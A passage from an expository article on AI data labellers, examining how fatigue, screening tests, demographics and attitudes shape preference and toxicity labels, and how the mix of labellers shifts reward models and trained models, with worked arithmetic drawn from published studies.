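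Labellers can be consistent without judging the same thing. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can rate consistently while they disagree about answers to a widow. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing labellers about how they interpret the criteria, and no score can replace those interviews.

### Fatigue, exposure and drift

A candidate usually takes a screening test once, when she is rested and hoping for a job. If hired, she may label for months. She may start skimming late in a shift, and after months of the work, a threat that once alarmed her may look routine. Her pay may also depend on finishing within a time limit that someone else has guessed. Only three of the 52 people Rothschild and colleagues interviewed described running a formal trial with workers to find out how long a task took, while 12 made a rough estimate themselves.

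Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions like these can change which responses labellers prefer. They use "state" to mean things such as a labeller's mood, attention and emotional control at the time of labelling. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but contains no measurements of people who rank model responses.

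Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite evidence from related jobs. Content moderators and people who label unsafe material have worked under conditions associated with lasting psychological strain, including repeated exposure to violence and abuse, high daily volumes, insecure contracts and little mental health support. Preference labellers might carry over strain from moderation work for the same vendor, or they might encounter disturbing material in the preference work itself, for example in prompts about suicide. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that public sources do not show how often either happens.

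Evidence that the work harms labellers also doesn't show that their labels changed. DeepMind surveyed Sparrow's raters about their well-being, but a labeller can be miserable and still label accurately. The harm is a reason to protect workers whether or not it affects the data.

The proposal itself is fairly specific. Under sustained strain, labellers would increasingly prefer responses that offer immediate sympathy, validate the user without reservation and delay any practical advice. Suppose a man writes that he can't get out of bed since his wife left. Rested labellers split evenly between a reply that stays with his grief and one that also suggests seeing a doctor. Strained labellers choose the first reply 65% of the time. If a fifth of the labels come from strained labellers, the sympathetic reply wins 53% of all comparisons:

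$$0.8 \times 0.50 + 0.2 \times 0.65 = 0.53$$

A reward model that fitted these labels perfectly would score the sympathetic reply about 0.12 higher than the other, whereas labels from rested labellers alone would give the two replies equal scores. The difference is small for one pair of replies, but it would recur across similar prompts, and the final stage of training could enlarge it. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the error, because it is always in the same direction.

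Shared conditions would also make the data less informative than they look. If 1,000 labellers work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, the average of their judgments is about as precise as an average from 48 independent people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these figures for illustration, and nobody has published the real correlation for preference labellers.

It is much more plausible that strain affects labellers' judgment in some way than that it makes them prefer warmer replies. A tired labeller might simply choose the shorter reply, and someone who had read hundreds of desperate messages might lose patience with sympathy. The paper lists other reasons a model might sound warm, including that the company wanted it to. Its proposed pilot study would compare three versions of an open model, Tulu 3, to test whether the measures of warmth work, but it could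 not show that labellers' working conditions had caused any difference between the versions.

The most direct test is to check whether the same labellers prefer validating replies more strongly as they see more disturbing material. Only vendors and developers have the records needed to do this. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable after analysts accounted for changes in prompts, models and instructions.

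Allowing for those changes is essential, because a labeller's results can change without her judgment getting worse. If she flags 20% of responses in her first week and 12% in her tenth, she may have grown numb, the model may have improved, or she may have learned that she had been flagging too much. Agreement between labellers can also fall because better models produce pairs of responses that are harder to tell apart.

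### Repeated items, hidden checks and retests

Developers have three main ways to find out what the first test missed, and they detect different problems.

| Check | What the developer does | What it can reveal | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | Shows labellers some earlier items again without announcing it | Guessing and unstable views | A labeller who flags nothing looks perfect |
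| Hidden checks | Mixes in items that the researchers have already labelled | Carelessness and gaps in knowledge | A careful dissenter looks careless |
| Retests | Gives labellers a comparable test weeks or months after hiring | Change since hiring | It does not explain the change |

Repeating items is the cheapest way to check whether a labeller answers consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't simply remember their answers. Each labeller needs at least 15 to 20 repeats for a usable estimate of consistency. In their example, five people label 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the $5,000 labelling cost.

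At a somewhat higher cost, a developer can also reword some items without changing their meaning and see whether the answers change. This is harder than it sounds because a small edit can create a different question. For example, someone can correctly answer yes to "Is this response accurate?" and no to "Is this response accurate and complete?"

Hidden checks have the same weakness as the original screening test, because the researchers decide the right answers. *Ruddit* (2021), which describes a dataset of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, reports that the researchers encouraged workers to follow their instincts but had labelled about 5% of the data themselves. They barred any worker who scored below 70% on those items and discarded all of that worker's labels. This rule removed careless workers, but if some of the items were debatable, it also removed people whose instincts differed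 from the researchers'.

Frequent checks can also be unfair. Someone who gets 80% of check items right in the long run has about a 9% chance of scoring below 70% on any given 20. A developer that dismissed workers for scoring below 70% on any block of 20 would lose about 60% of such workers within ten blocks. It would be fairer to count all of a worker's answers together and have someone read the mismatches before dismissing anyone.

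Hidden checks are best for questions with settled answers, such as whether a dose of paracetamol is safe for a toddler. They also catch labellers who flag nothing, whom repeated items would miss. Attention checks, which require the reader to pick a particular option, show only that a person read the instruction. Workers called one of Rothschild and colleagues' interviewees an "evil genius" because of the checks, which suggests that some of them try workers' patience.

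A retest is the natural way to check for drift, but labellers may remember the original items, so the developer needs a second set of similar difficulty. The developer also has to allow for chance, since someone whose true agreement stays at 80% can easily score 33 out of 40 in January and 29 in June. For important datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend having the same labellers redo 20–30% of their items after one or two weeks. They estimate that a full programme, which also includes interviews and comparisons between groups, would raise the cost of labelling by at least half.

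None of this reveals the effect of fatigue or disturbing material unless the developer also controls when people see the repeated items. It could randomly assign them to the start or end of a shift, or to the hour before or after a batch of abuse transcripts. If a labeller repeats her earlier answers 95% of the time in the morning and 75% after the transcripts, it makes more sense to change her schedule than to dismiss her, since a replacement would work the same shift.

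Weerasooriya and colleagues tried to limit such strain from the start. They kept each batch to 30 comments and drew a third of each batch from comments that almost all their automatic classifiers had rated inoffensive. Many participants wrote that they had enjoyed the task, though the researchers did not compare their labels with those of people who had worked through longer or harsher batches.

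## Whether labellers' backgrounds change what they judge harmful

OpenAI asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging, presumably because it expected people with different backgrounds to notice different things. Researchers have tested whether they do by showing the same texts to people of different ages, ethnicities, countries and beliefs. Most of these studies used social-media posts, but one large dataset contains conversations with a chatbot.

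### A hundred verdicts on the same conversation

For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke an early chatbot into an unsafe answer. They kept the ratings of 104, after removing people who had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. Most labelling projects collect only three to five ratings per conversation. With so few, a 3–2 split could mean that the public is divided or that one rater was careless.

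Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If they answered "yes" to any, the researchers counted their overall verdict as "unsafe". 33% of verdicts were unsafe, just over 60% were safe and 6% were unsure. Two raters could both be counted as judging a response unsafe even if one thought it incited hatred and the other thought it promoted a brand.

Labellers' professional training also made a large difference. Google's own trust and safety experts labelled every conversation too, and disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of them. In nearly all of those cases, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". A candidate who always agreed with the majority would match the experts on only 66% of conversations, and so would fail a test that required 75% agreement with them.

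*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of 23 Black raters judged one chatbot conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of 25 White raters. In the conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their subject, so it is not typical.

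Across all the conversations, the researchers found no clear difference in harm ratings by ethnicity or gender alone. They combined the 350 conversations with 990 others that people in India and the United States had rated, for a total of 252 raters. Their statistical model gave each rater and each conversation its own baseline, so that a strict rater or a nasty conversation would not distort the comparison between groups.

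These baselines accounted for 59% of the variation in verdicts, and adding demographics and the phase of data collection raised this only to 60%. A rater's baseline already includes whatever her background contributed, so the one-point increase does not show how much demographics explain. Without the baselines, demographics and phase together accounted for 28%, but phase made the largest difference, and the last phase used different conversations. Homan and colleagues also report a strong effect of age, but contradict themselves about whether older or younger people gave more "unsafe" verdicts.

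### Offensive comments and polite emails

Pei and Jurgens's *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* introduces POPQUORN, a dataset labelled by people recruited in proportion to the US population by sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people rated how offensive they found Reddit comments, from 1 to 5. Each of the 1,500 comments received about nine ratings.

On average, Black raters scored the same comments 0.29 points higher than White raters, after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and education. The largest gap between age groups was 0.49 points, between people aged 60–64 and those aged 25–29. Men and women gave almost identical ratings, and education made no significant difference.

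In another task, 506 people rated the politeness of emails from the energy company Enron. Black participants tended to rate the same email as more polite than other participants did. Since they gave higher numbers for both offensiveness and politeness, part of the difference may come from how they used the five-point scale. The averages alone don't show whether they saw harms that other people missed.

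The statistics also make the differences look more certain than they are. Pei and Jurgens adjusted for some comments being worse than others, but they do not describe adjusting for some raters being stricter than others. Each person rated 50 comments, so one strict 62-year-old could count as 50 pieces of evidence about people in their early sixties.

Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with the original scores from Ruddit, the dataset that supplied the comments. White raters' average scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the originals, while the figure for Black and Asian raters was about 0.4. The researchers take this as a sign that the original labellers were more likely to be White. But an average of several ratings is less noisy than a single one, and most comments must have had more White raters than Black or Asian ones. Suppose each comment had six White raters and one Black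 rater. With the dataset's agreement of 0.29 between individuals, the expected correlation for a single White rater would be

$$\frac{0.66}{\sqrt{6 / (1 + 5 \times 0.29)}} \approx 0.42$$

The number of raters could therefore explain the whole gap, whoever labelled Ruddit.

### Comments about a rater's own group

To find out whether people are more alert to attacks on their own group, a researcher has to separate that alertness from general strictness. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, did this with 50,000 comments from Reddit, YouTube and Twitter. About 10,000 people had rated the comments on ten questions, such as whether a comment was disrespectful or called for violence. The basic model is

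$$\log \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

The left side compares the chance that a rater gives rating *k* with the chance that she gives the rating just below it. This depends on how hateful the comment is (θ), how extreme the question is (δ), how reluctant the rater is to give high ratings (α), and how hard it is to reach *k* on the scale (τₖ). A question about genocide has a higher δ than one about disrespect because a comment has to be much worse to get a high rating on the genocide question.

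If a Black rater and a White rater are equally strict about comments on immigrants, women and Christians, the model would predict similar ratings from them for a comment about Black people. If Black raters consistently give such comments higher ratings than the model predicts, their general strictness can't be the reason.

Sachdeva and colleagues found that raters were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments that targeted the raters' own racial group, even after adjusting for how hateful each comment was. The researchers call this "sensitivity" rather than "bias" because there is no agreed correct answer for raters to depart from.

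What people think of other groups also affects their labels. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues asked 857 American adults, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, to judge 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each of eight groups, including women, Muslims, immigrants and communists. Participants also rated a typical member of each group for friendliness, helpfulness, peacefulness and intelligence. The researchers used the intelligence rating to measure perceived competence.

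Participants labelled 3% more of the posts about a group as hate speech for each extra point they gave the group for competence on an eight-point scale. Someone who gave a group the top score would label about 23% more posts than someone who gave it the lowest. Ratings of the group's warmth made no significant difference. A labeller who thinks poorly of a group may therefore miss some attacks on it, although the effect is modest and a single question about intelligence is a crude measure of a stereotype.

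### Raters' political and racial attitudes

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, directly compared demographics with beliefs. They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts: five with anti-Black content, five in African American English, and five with swearing not aimed at any group. Participants then answered questions about their attitudes. The measure of racist beliefs covered resentment of minorities and denial that racial inequality exists.

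The table shows correlations between raters' attitudes and their average ratings. A dash means that the researchers found no significant association.

| Attitude | Anti-Black posts rated offensive | African American English rated racist | Swearing rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | – | – |
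| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | – | 0.25 |

Racist beliefs accounted for about 26% of the variation between raters in how offensive they found the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.51), while race accounted for only about 1%. Black raters gave these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and White raters gave them 3.59. Women rated them somewhat higher than men did.

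The strongest correlation is partly between two measures of the same opinion. One of the anti-Black posts claimed that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", and people who agree with that would probably score highly for racist beliefs and see little wrong with the post. The result is still useful to a developer, because hiring both Black and White raters would not have ensured a mixture of opinions about such posts.

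Sap and colleagues then had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six raters per post. People with stronger racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, although the first study found no difference in offensiveness. Black and White raters did not differ in how offensive they found these posts in either study.

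Research on sexism has found similar results. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues had 109 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers label tweets directed at women in public life. Workers' politics, personality, sexist attitudes and sense of moral integrity were related to how many tweets they labelled as hate speech and how often they agreed with the researchers' expert labels. The researchers acknowledge that agreeing with experts is not the same as being right.

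### Twenty-one countries

Aida Davani, who led the study of stereotypes, also led a much larger study, *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), in which 4,309 people in 21 countries rated the offensiveness of social-media comments in English. The dataset has 4,554 comments, each rated by at least three people in each of eight regions. Participants also completed a questionnaire about moral values such as care, loyalty and purity.

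Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) analysed the ratings in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*. Average offensiveness was highest in the Arab countries, at 1.19, and lowest in Oceania and in a group of East and Southeast Asian countries, at 0.80. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The differences remained after the researchers allowed for age, gender or social status. Giving half the participants a definition of extremely offensive language reduced the regional differences but did not remove them.

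The same analysis contains the strongest evidence against selecting labellers by region. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, while countries accounted for 2.9% and regions for 0.7%. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a 2018 study of workers from 50 countries that also found larger differences between individuals than between countries.

Moral values explained some of the differences between individuals. People who cared more about avoiding harm to others than was usual in their country gave higher offensiveness ratings, by 0.14 points for each extra point on a five-point scale. For purity, the increase was 0.05 points. Both increases are small, so most of the differences in strictness between individuals remained unexplained.

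Grouping people by moral values did not clearly improve on grouping them by region. In *D3CODE*, Davani and colleagues sorted participants into six clusters with similar moral values. They then divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with outsiders, so a score above 1 means people agreed more with their own group. Regions scored between 1.00 and 1.36. The moral clusters ranged from 0.75 to 1.46, so one scored higher than any region, while members of another agreed more with outsiders than with each other. Agreement was low even within regions, between 0.09 and 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

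Participants could also say that they didn't understand a comment. People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose this option for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the East and Southeast Asian group. The comments were in English and many came from American debates, so people in China or Vietnam probably didn't understand them better than people in the United States did, and some participants probably guessed. Women also chose this option more often than men, which is another reason to be cautious about asking candidates how comfortable they feel judging a subject.

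### How groups can differ when membership predicts little

Two groups can differ reliably on average even when knowing someone's group is a poor guide to what that person will judge harmful. Suppose a researcher shows a chatbot's joke about farmers to 1,000 villagers and 1,000 city dwellers. If 60% of the villagers and 40% of the city dwellers object, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

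A developer's best guess is that a particular villager will object, but that guess will be wrong 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If the developer picks one villager and one city dweller at random, they will give the same answer in 48% of cases, and only the city dweller will object in another 16%. Where people live explains just 4% of the variation in their answers.

A developer that hires one villager to represent villagers therefore has a 40% chance of hiring someone who sees nothing wrong with the joke. *D3CODE* mentions Orlikowski and colleagues, who argue against modelling labellers as members of groups. The title of their paper refers to the "ecological fallacy", the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from facts about their group.

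However, groups can differ greatly on particular subjects even when group membership explains only a small share of the overall variation. If two groups differ by a full point on two comments out of 40 and agree about the rest, their average ratings will differ by only 0.05 points. In an analysis of all 40 comments together, group membership would seem hardly to matter, even though those two comments may be the ones the developer needs the group's help with.

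The evidence suggests that this happens. In *D3CODE*, the regions disagreed more about comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation than about other comments, even though the researchers had chosen those other comments because people were likely to disagree about them. Verdicts on the "lynching tree" conversation also differed sharply by race, while verdicts across the whole dataset did not. The 0.7% figure for regions is therefore a good reason not to assume that people from one region share a general standard of offence, but a weaker reason not to ask Muslims about comments on Islam.

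Some of the 39.5% for individuals may also come from habits that have little to do with values, such as avoiding the top of every scale or judging similar comments inconsistently.

### Why combinations of groups need more raters

Homan and colleagues found clearer effects when they considered ethnicity and gender together. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, while East Asian women were less likely. These differences would partly cancel out if a developer looked only at the average for women.

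Estimating such combinations takes many more people. Suppose *N* raters divide equally into women and men and, within each sex, into two ethnic groups. If σ is the standard deviation of individual ratings, the standard error for the average gap between women and men is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

To find out whether the gap is larger in one ethnic group than in the other, the researcher has to calculate a gap within each group and subtract one from the other. Each of these gaps depends on half as many people, and the subtraction combines their errors:

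$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference between gaps}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With 104 raters and one conversation, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points for the gap between women and men, and about 38 for the difference between two such gaps. Because the second margin is twice as large, reducing it to 19 points would take four times as many raters, or 416.

Showing the same people more conversations does not make up for having few raters in each demographic group. Aroyo and colleagues planned for about ten raters in each of 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, or about five once gender is included. After those five had rated 350 conversations, a researcher would know a great deal about their judgements but still very little about how other people of the same age group, ethnicity and gender would judge.

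Homan and colleagues estimated that Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education had 3.12 times the odds of White raters of calling content unsafe, but the 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 15.71, so they could even be slightly less likely to do so. The whole study had only ten Indigenous raters, and the category included Native Hawaiians, American Indians and Indigenous Mexicans, who may have little in common. Including them was still worthwhile because it revealed a possible difference to investigate, but ten people are too few to justify a hiring policy.

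### From social-media posts to chatbot responses

All of these studies used comments or posts from social media, except for DICES and the emails in POPQUORN. Their findings apply most directly to harm flags, because a stricter labeller will flag more.

They apply less directly to comparisons, from which reward models usually learn. Suppose responses A and B have levels of offensiveness θ_A and θ_B, and a labeller's general reluctance to call anything offensive is α. When she compares the two responses, her reluctance cancels out:

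$$(\theta_A - \alpha) - (\theta_B - \alpha) = \theta_A - \theta_B$$

Strict and lenient labellers can therefore rank the same two responses in the same order. If older people rate everything half a point higher, as the POPQUORN results might suggest, their rankings need not differ from anyone else's. But a difference in strictness that depends on the subject can change the ranking. A labeller with strong racist beliefs may be less troubled than most people by a response that belittles Black people and more troubled by one written in African American English, so she could rank the two in the opposite order.

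The texts also differ. A rater has to guess what the person who wrote a post meant and whether they belong to the group they are mocking, whereas the reader of a chatbot's response can see the request that prompted it. Assistants mostly write in standard English, so prejudice against a dialect might affect how labellers read users' requests more than how they read the answers. A labeller who mistakes a friendly request in African American English for an aggressive one might prefer a refusal, but none of these studies tested that.

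Most of the researchers also chose texts that were likely to divide people. POPQUORN favours borderline comments, expert labellers had already disagreed about the Gab posts, and the DICES conversations came from people trying to make a chatbot misbehave. Labellers would presumably disagree less about ordinary requests, such as for a cover letter or a recipe, so the results are a better guide to sensitive requests than to ordinary ones.

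DICES comes closest to the work that labellers do. It shows that people disagree about the safety of chatbot responses, and that race can matter a great deal for a particular conversation. But its raters judged one response at a time, so it does not show how often race would change which of two responses a labeller prefers.

### When to select for groups, attitudes or experience

Differences in labellers' overall strictness are a poor reason to hire by group. A developer should not assume that a labeller is lenient because of her nationality. If one labeller flags twice as many responses as another, the developer can compare their work on shared items and adjust for the difference.

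Differences between groups on a particular subject are a better reason to recruit members of a group, especially when the purpose is to find harms that others miss. If the percentages for the "lynching tree" conversation were accurate for the wider population, two White raters would have a 59% chance of including at least one who called it unsafe, and two Black raters would have a 91% chance. The developer gains a lot from including Black raters, but it should include several and send them the conversations for which their knowledge matters. A single Black rater would have a 30% chance of not calling it unsafe, which might wrongly reassure everyone else.

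But D3CODE warns against treating any cultural group's labels as more correct than another's, or assuming that a group that takes offence more often needs a different moderation policy.

Attitudes are worth selecting for when the developer has already decided what counts as harmful. If its rules say that belittling Black people is unacceptable, it needs labellers who will notice when a post does so, and the study by Sap and colleagues suggests that their beliefs matter far more than their race. A questionnaire about racism would be easy to fake, since most applicants could guess the answers the company wanted. It would be better for the screening test to include examples of subtle racism, which candidates should flag, and harmless posts in African American English, which they shouldn't.

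The same selection would invalidate a study of public opinion. It would also be a mistake to infer a labeller's judgments from their politics. Conservatives in the study were less likely on average than liberals to find anti-Black posts offensive, but many conservatives would have rated the posts as offensive as liberals did.

A labeller's experience is often more relevant to the developer's needs than her demographic category. *D3CODE* has no data on caste or sexual orientation, so a developer who selected labellers using its categories could hire ten Indians without learning whether any would recognise a caste insult. A candidate who has worked with Dalit families might recognise one, even if she grew up in another country.

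However, experience does not always make people more sensitive to toxic content. Homan and colleagues cite a 2021 study of 17,280 raters in which LGBTQ+ people were more likely than others to rate posts as toxic, while people who had often seen others targeted by toxic content were less likely to do so. The latter group may have learned to distinguish real threats from empty ones, or they may have become used to abuse. A developer could find out which by asking such raters to judge examples and explain their answers.

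## How the labeller pool shapes the trained model

Groups of labellers can disagree sharply about some responses even when they agree about most. A reward model is trained on all the groups' labels together, so how it scores the disputed responses depends partly on how many labels each group supplies.

### The same opinions in two pools

Suppose a 24-year-old woman asks a chatbot how to tell her parents she is moving in with her boyfriend. Response X advises her to announce the decision and hold firm. Response Y suggests that she first talk to an aunt her parents trust. Labellers in group A, who grew up in families where adult children make such decisions alone, prefer X 60% of the time. Labellers in group B, who grew up in families that decide together, prefer X 10% of the time.

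If group A supplies 90% of the labels, X wins 55% of them:

$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.55$$

Under the pairwise rule, a reward model that fits these labels perfectly will score X higher than Y by

$$\ln \frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 0.20$$

If each group supplies half the labels, labellers choose X only 35% of the time and the gap becomes −0.62. The reward model now scores Y higher than X, although neither group's preferences have changed.

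The last stage of training enlarges the gap. The best possible balance between a high score and a small penalty for drifting from the starting model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π₀ is the starting model, β is the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. When we divide the formula for X by the formula for Y, *Z* cancels, so training multiplies the odds of X over Y by *e*^(gap/β). With a β of 0.1, which *Beyond the Safety Bundle* used to train its models, a gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

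The last column of the table assumes that the starting model was equally likely to write either response.

| Labels from A and B | Labels for X | Reward gap | Odds of X multiplied by | Model writes X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 55% | +0.20 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 80% and 20% | 50% | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 75% and 25% | 47.5% | −0.10 | 0.37 | 27% |
| 50% and 50% | 35% | −0.62 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

A narrow majority among the labels becomes a large one in the model's answers. With a β of 1, the model would write X 55% of the time, as often as the first pool of labellers chose it. The smaller β is, the closer the model comes to always giving the majority's answer. Real training stops short of this optimum and reward models fit their labels imperfectly, so these numbers are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

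A screening test can shift a pool this far without anyone intending it. Suppose group A makes up 75% of a team, group B makes up the rest, and everyone labels at the same speed, so Y, the advice to talk to the aunt, wins narrowly. The developer then introduces a cut-off that removes two-thirds of group B for disagreeing with the researchers, and nobody from group A. Group A's share rises to 90%, and the model's usual advice changes to holding firm.

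### What a single label leaves out

The developer may not notice that groups of labellers disagree. Suppose it collects one label on each of 1,000 similar requests, and 550 favour the firmer response. Its records would look the same under three different explanations. The labellers may all be nearly indifferent, each with a 55% chance of picking the firmer response on any request. They may all agree that firmness is better for 550 of the requests and tact for the other 450. Or the pool may contain two groups that disagree about which response is better.

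A second label from another person would help with only part of this. If the requests differ and everyone agrees about each one, the two labels will always match. If the labellers are indifferent or belong to groups A and B, the labels will match about half the time:

$$0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 0.505$$

To tell whether labellers are indifferent or divided by group, the developer also has to record who gave each label and compare people's choices across many requests. Two labellers from group B would agree 82% of the time. OpenAI could not have used its survey of InstructGPT's labellers for this comparison, because the survey was anonymous.

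### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity or the instructions they followed.

A reward model trained in the usual way provably ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule scores each response by the share of comparisons it wins against each alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

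With two responses, the Borda count picks the majority's choice. With three, it can pick a different one. Suppose response Z advises the woman to tell her parents nothing. If 55% of labels come from people who rank the responses X, Y, Z, and the other 45% come from people who rank them Y, Z, X, the Borda count picks Y even though the majority prefers X.

| Response | Share won against each alternative | Average |
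|---|---|---|
| X (hold firm) | 55% against Y, 55% against Z | 55% |
| Y (talk to the aunt) | 45% against X, 100% against Z | 72.5% |
| Z (say nothing) | 45% against X, 0% against Y | 22.5% |

Y gets the highest score, although a majority prefers X to both Y and Z. That may be a good outcome, because everybody finds Y tolerable and 45% like X least. But X would have won if the developer had not included Z.

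Labellers who understood this could exploit it. If X's supporters pretended to like Y least, Y's average would fall to 45% and X would win with 55%. As Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, voting theorists have long known that the Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. A contractor paid by the task is unlikely to know enough about other labellers' choices to try this, but an organised group might.

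The paper's main example of harm is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of the feedback comes from these users, that the information costs each of them one unit of annoyance, and that it is worth ten units to each of the others. On average, mentioning the grant does good:

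$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$$

A response that benefits people more on average can still lose 80% of comparisons, in which case the reward model scores it lower. This can happen because a comparison records which response a person prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

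They don't conclude that developers should always give more weight to strong feelings, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also find that hidden context does little harm when it adds the same kind of random error to every response, because the reward model still ranks responses by their average benefit. Occasional guessing by labellers is therefore less of a threat than having few labellers from a group that consistently objects to one kind of answer.

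### Three toxicity classifiers

The arithmetic shows what could happen to a trained model. To test whether it does, researchers have to train models on different people's labels and keep everything else the same. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) did this in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* with classifiers, which score text for toxicity rather than generate it.

A vendor recruited three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35: African American, LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither. Candidates answered 50 screening questions and needed 75% to continue. The researchers left out ambiguous examples about the two groups because they did not want to tell members of those groups what the right answers were. This is a sensible way to test whether people understand the task without rejecting them for the knowledge that makes them useful.

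All three pools rated the same 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment, which produced 382,500 sets of ratings.

The pools differed only slightly on average. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were about 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and did not differ significantly from the African American pool's. The largest gap was for threats, where the control pool's odds were 29% lower than the African American pool's. On about 12% of comments, the average toxicity rating from each specialised pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on the four-point scale.

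Chance could explain most of that 12%. If individual ratings of a disputed comment have a standard deviation of one point, the averages of two sets of five raters from the same pool will differ by at least a point about 11% of the time. Chance could also explain the paper's most striking examples. One is a sarcastic remark about who gets labelled a terrorist, which all five control raters and none of the African American raters considered toxic. If every rater, whatever their identity, had a 50% chance of calling each of 5,000 comments toxic, about ten comments would split the two groups completely.

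Of the comments with large differences, 71% mentioned one of the groups, compared with 49% of those with no difference. This is better evidence, but the gap may exist partly because comments about race and sexuality divide people within every pool.

The researchers then trained a version of BERT, a small language model, on each pool's ratings. The table shows how well the classifiers separated toxic from harmless comments in three test sets. A score of 1 means that a classifier always rates toxic comments as more toxic than harmless ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Perspective, Google's public toxicity detector, was trained on far more data.

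| Classifier | Synthetic comments | HateCheck | News comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control pool's | 0.973 | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| LGBTQ pool's | 0.987 | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| African American pool's | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.914 |
| Perspective | 0.994 | 0.664 | 0.974 |

No pool produced the best classifier on every test. The classifier trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels scored highest on HateCheck, a set of hate-speech examples, and lowest on news comments. The tests' correct answers did not come from specialised pools, so a classifier that had learned to recognise something ordinary raters miss could be marked wrong for it.

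The differences are easier to see in individual scores, although the researchers picked comments on which the classifiers disagreed most.

| Comment, in summary | Control | Specialised pool |
|---|---|---|
| The writer supports gay rights and rejects the idea that gay marriage is a sin | 0.52 | 0.12 (LGBTQ) |
| The writer asks how gay people doing what is natural to them fails to love God | 0.39 | 0.73 (LGBTQ) |
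| The writer mocks the idea that all Black people think alike | 0.56 | 0.25 (African American) |
| The writer compares homicide totals by race | 0.18 | 0.39 (African American) |

The first and third rows look like improvements, since the control classifier had given friendly comments high toxicity scores. In the second row, the LGBTQ pool's classifier seems to have made the same mistake with a comment whose writer appears to be defending gay people.

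Sensitivity to one group did not reliably carry over to another either. Goyal and colleagues checked how often the classifiers confused harmless comments containing an identity term with toxic comments that lacked it. The African American pool's classifier did better than the control for "Muslim" but worse for "gay" and "queer". The LGBTQ pool's classifier did better than the control for all three, though only slightly for "gay".

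The classifiers were the same type of model and were trained on the same comments, so the differences between them must come from the ratings or from chance in training. It is less certain how much comes from the raters' identities without a second control pool, which would have shown how far two classifiers differ when their raters have the same background.

### Language models trained on different groups' feedback

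*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment on models that write responses. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. The answers came from a model without safety training, which they sometimes told to respond as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

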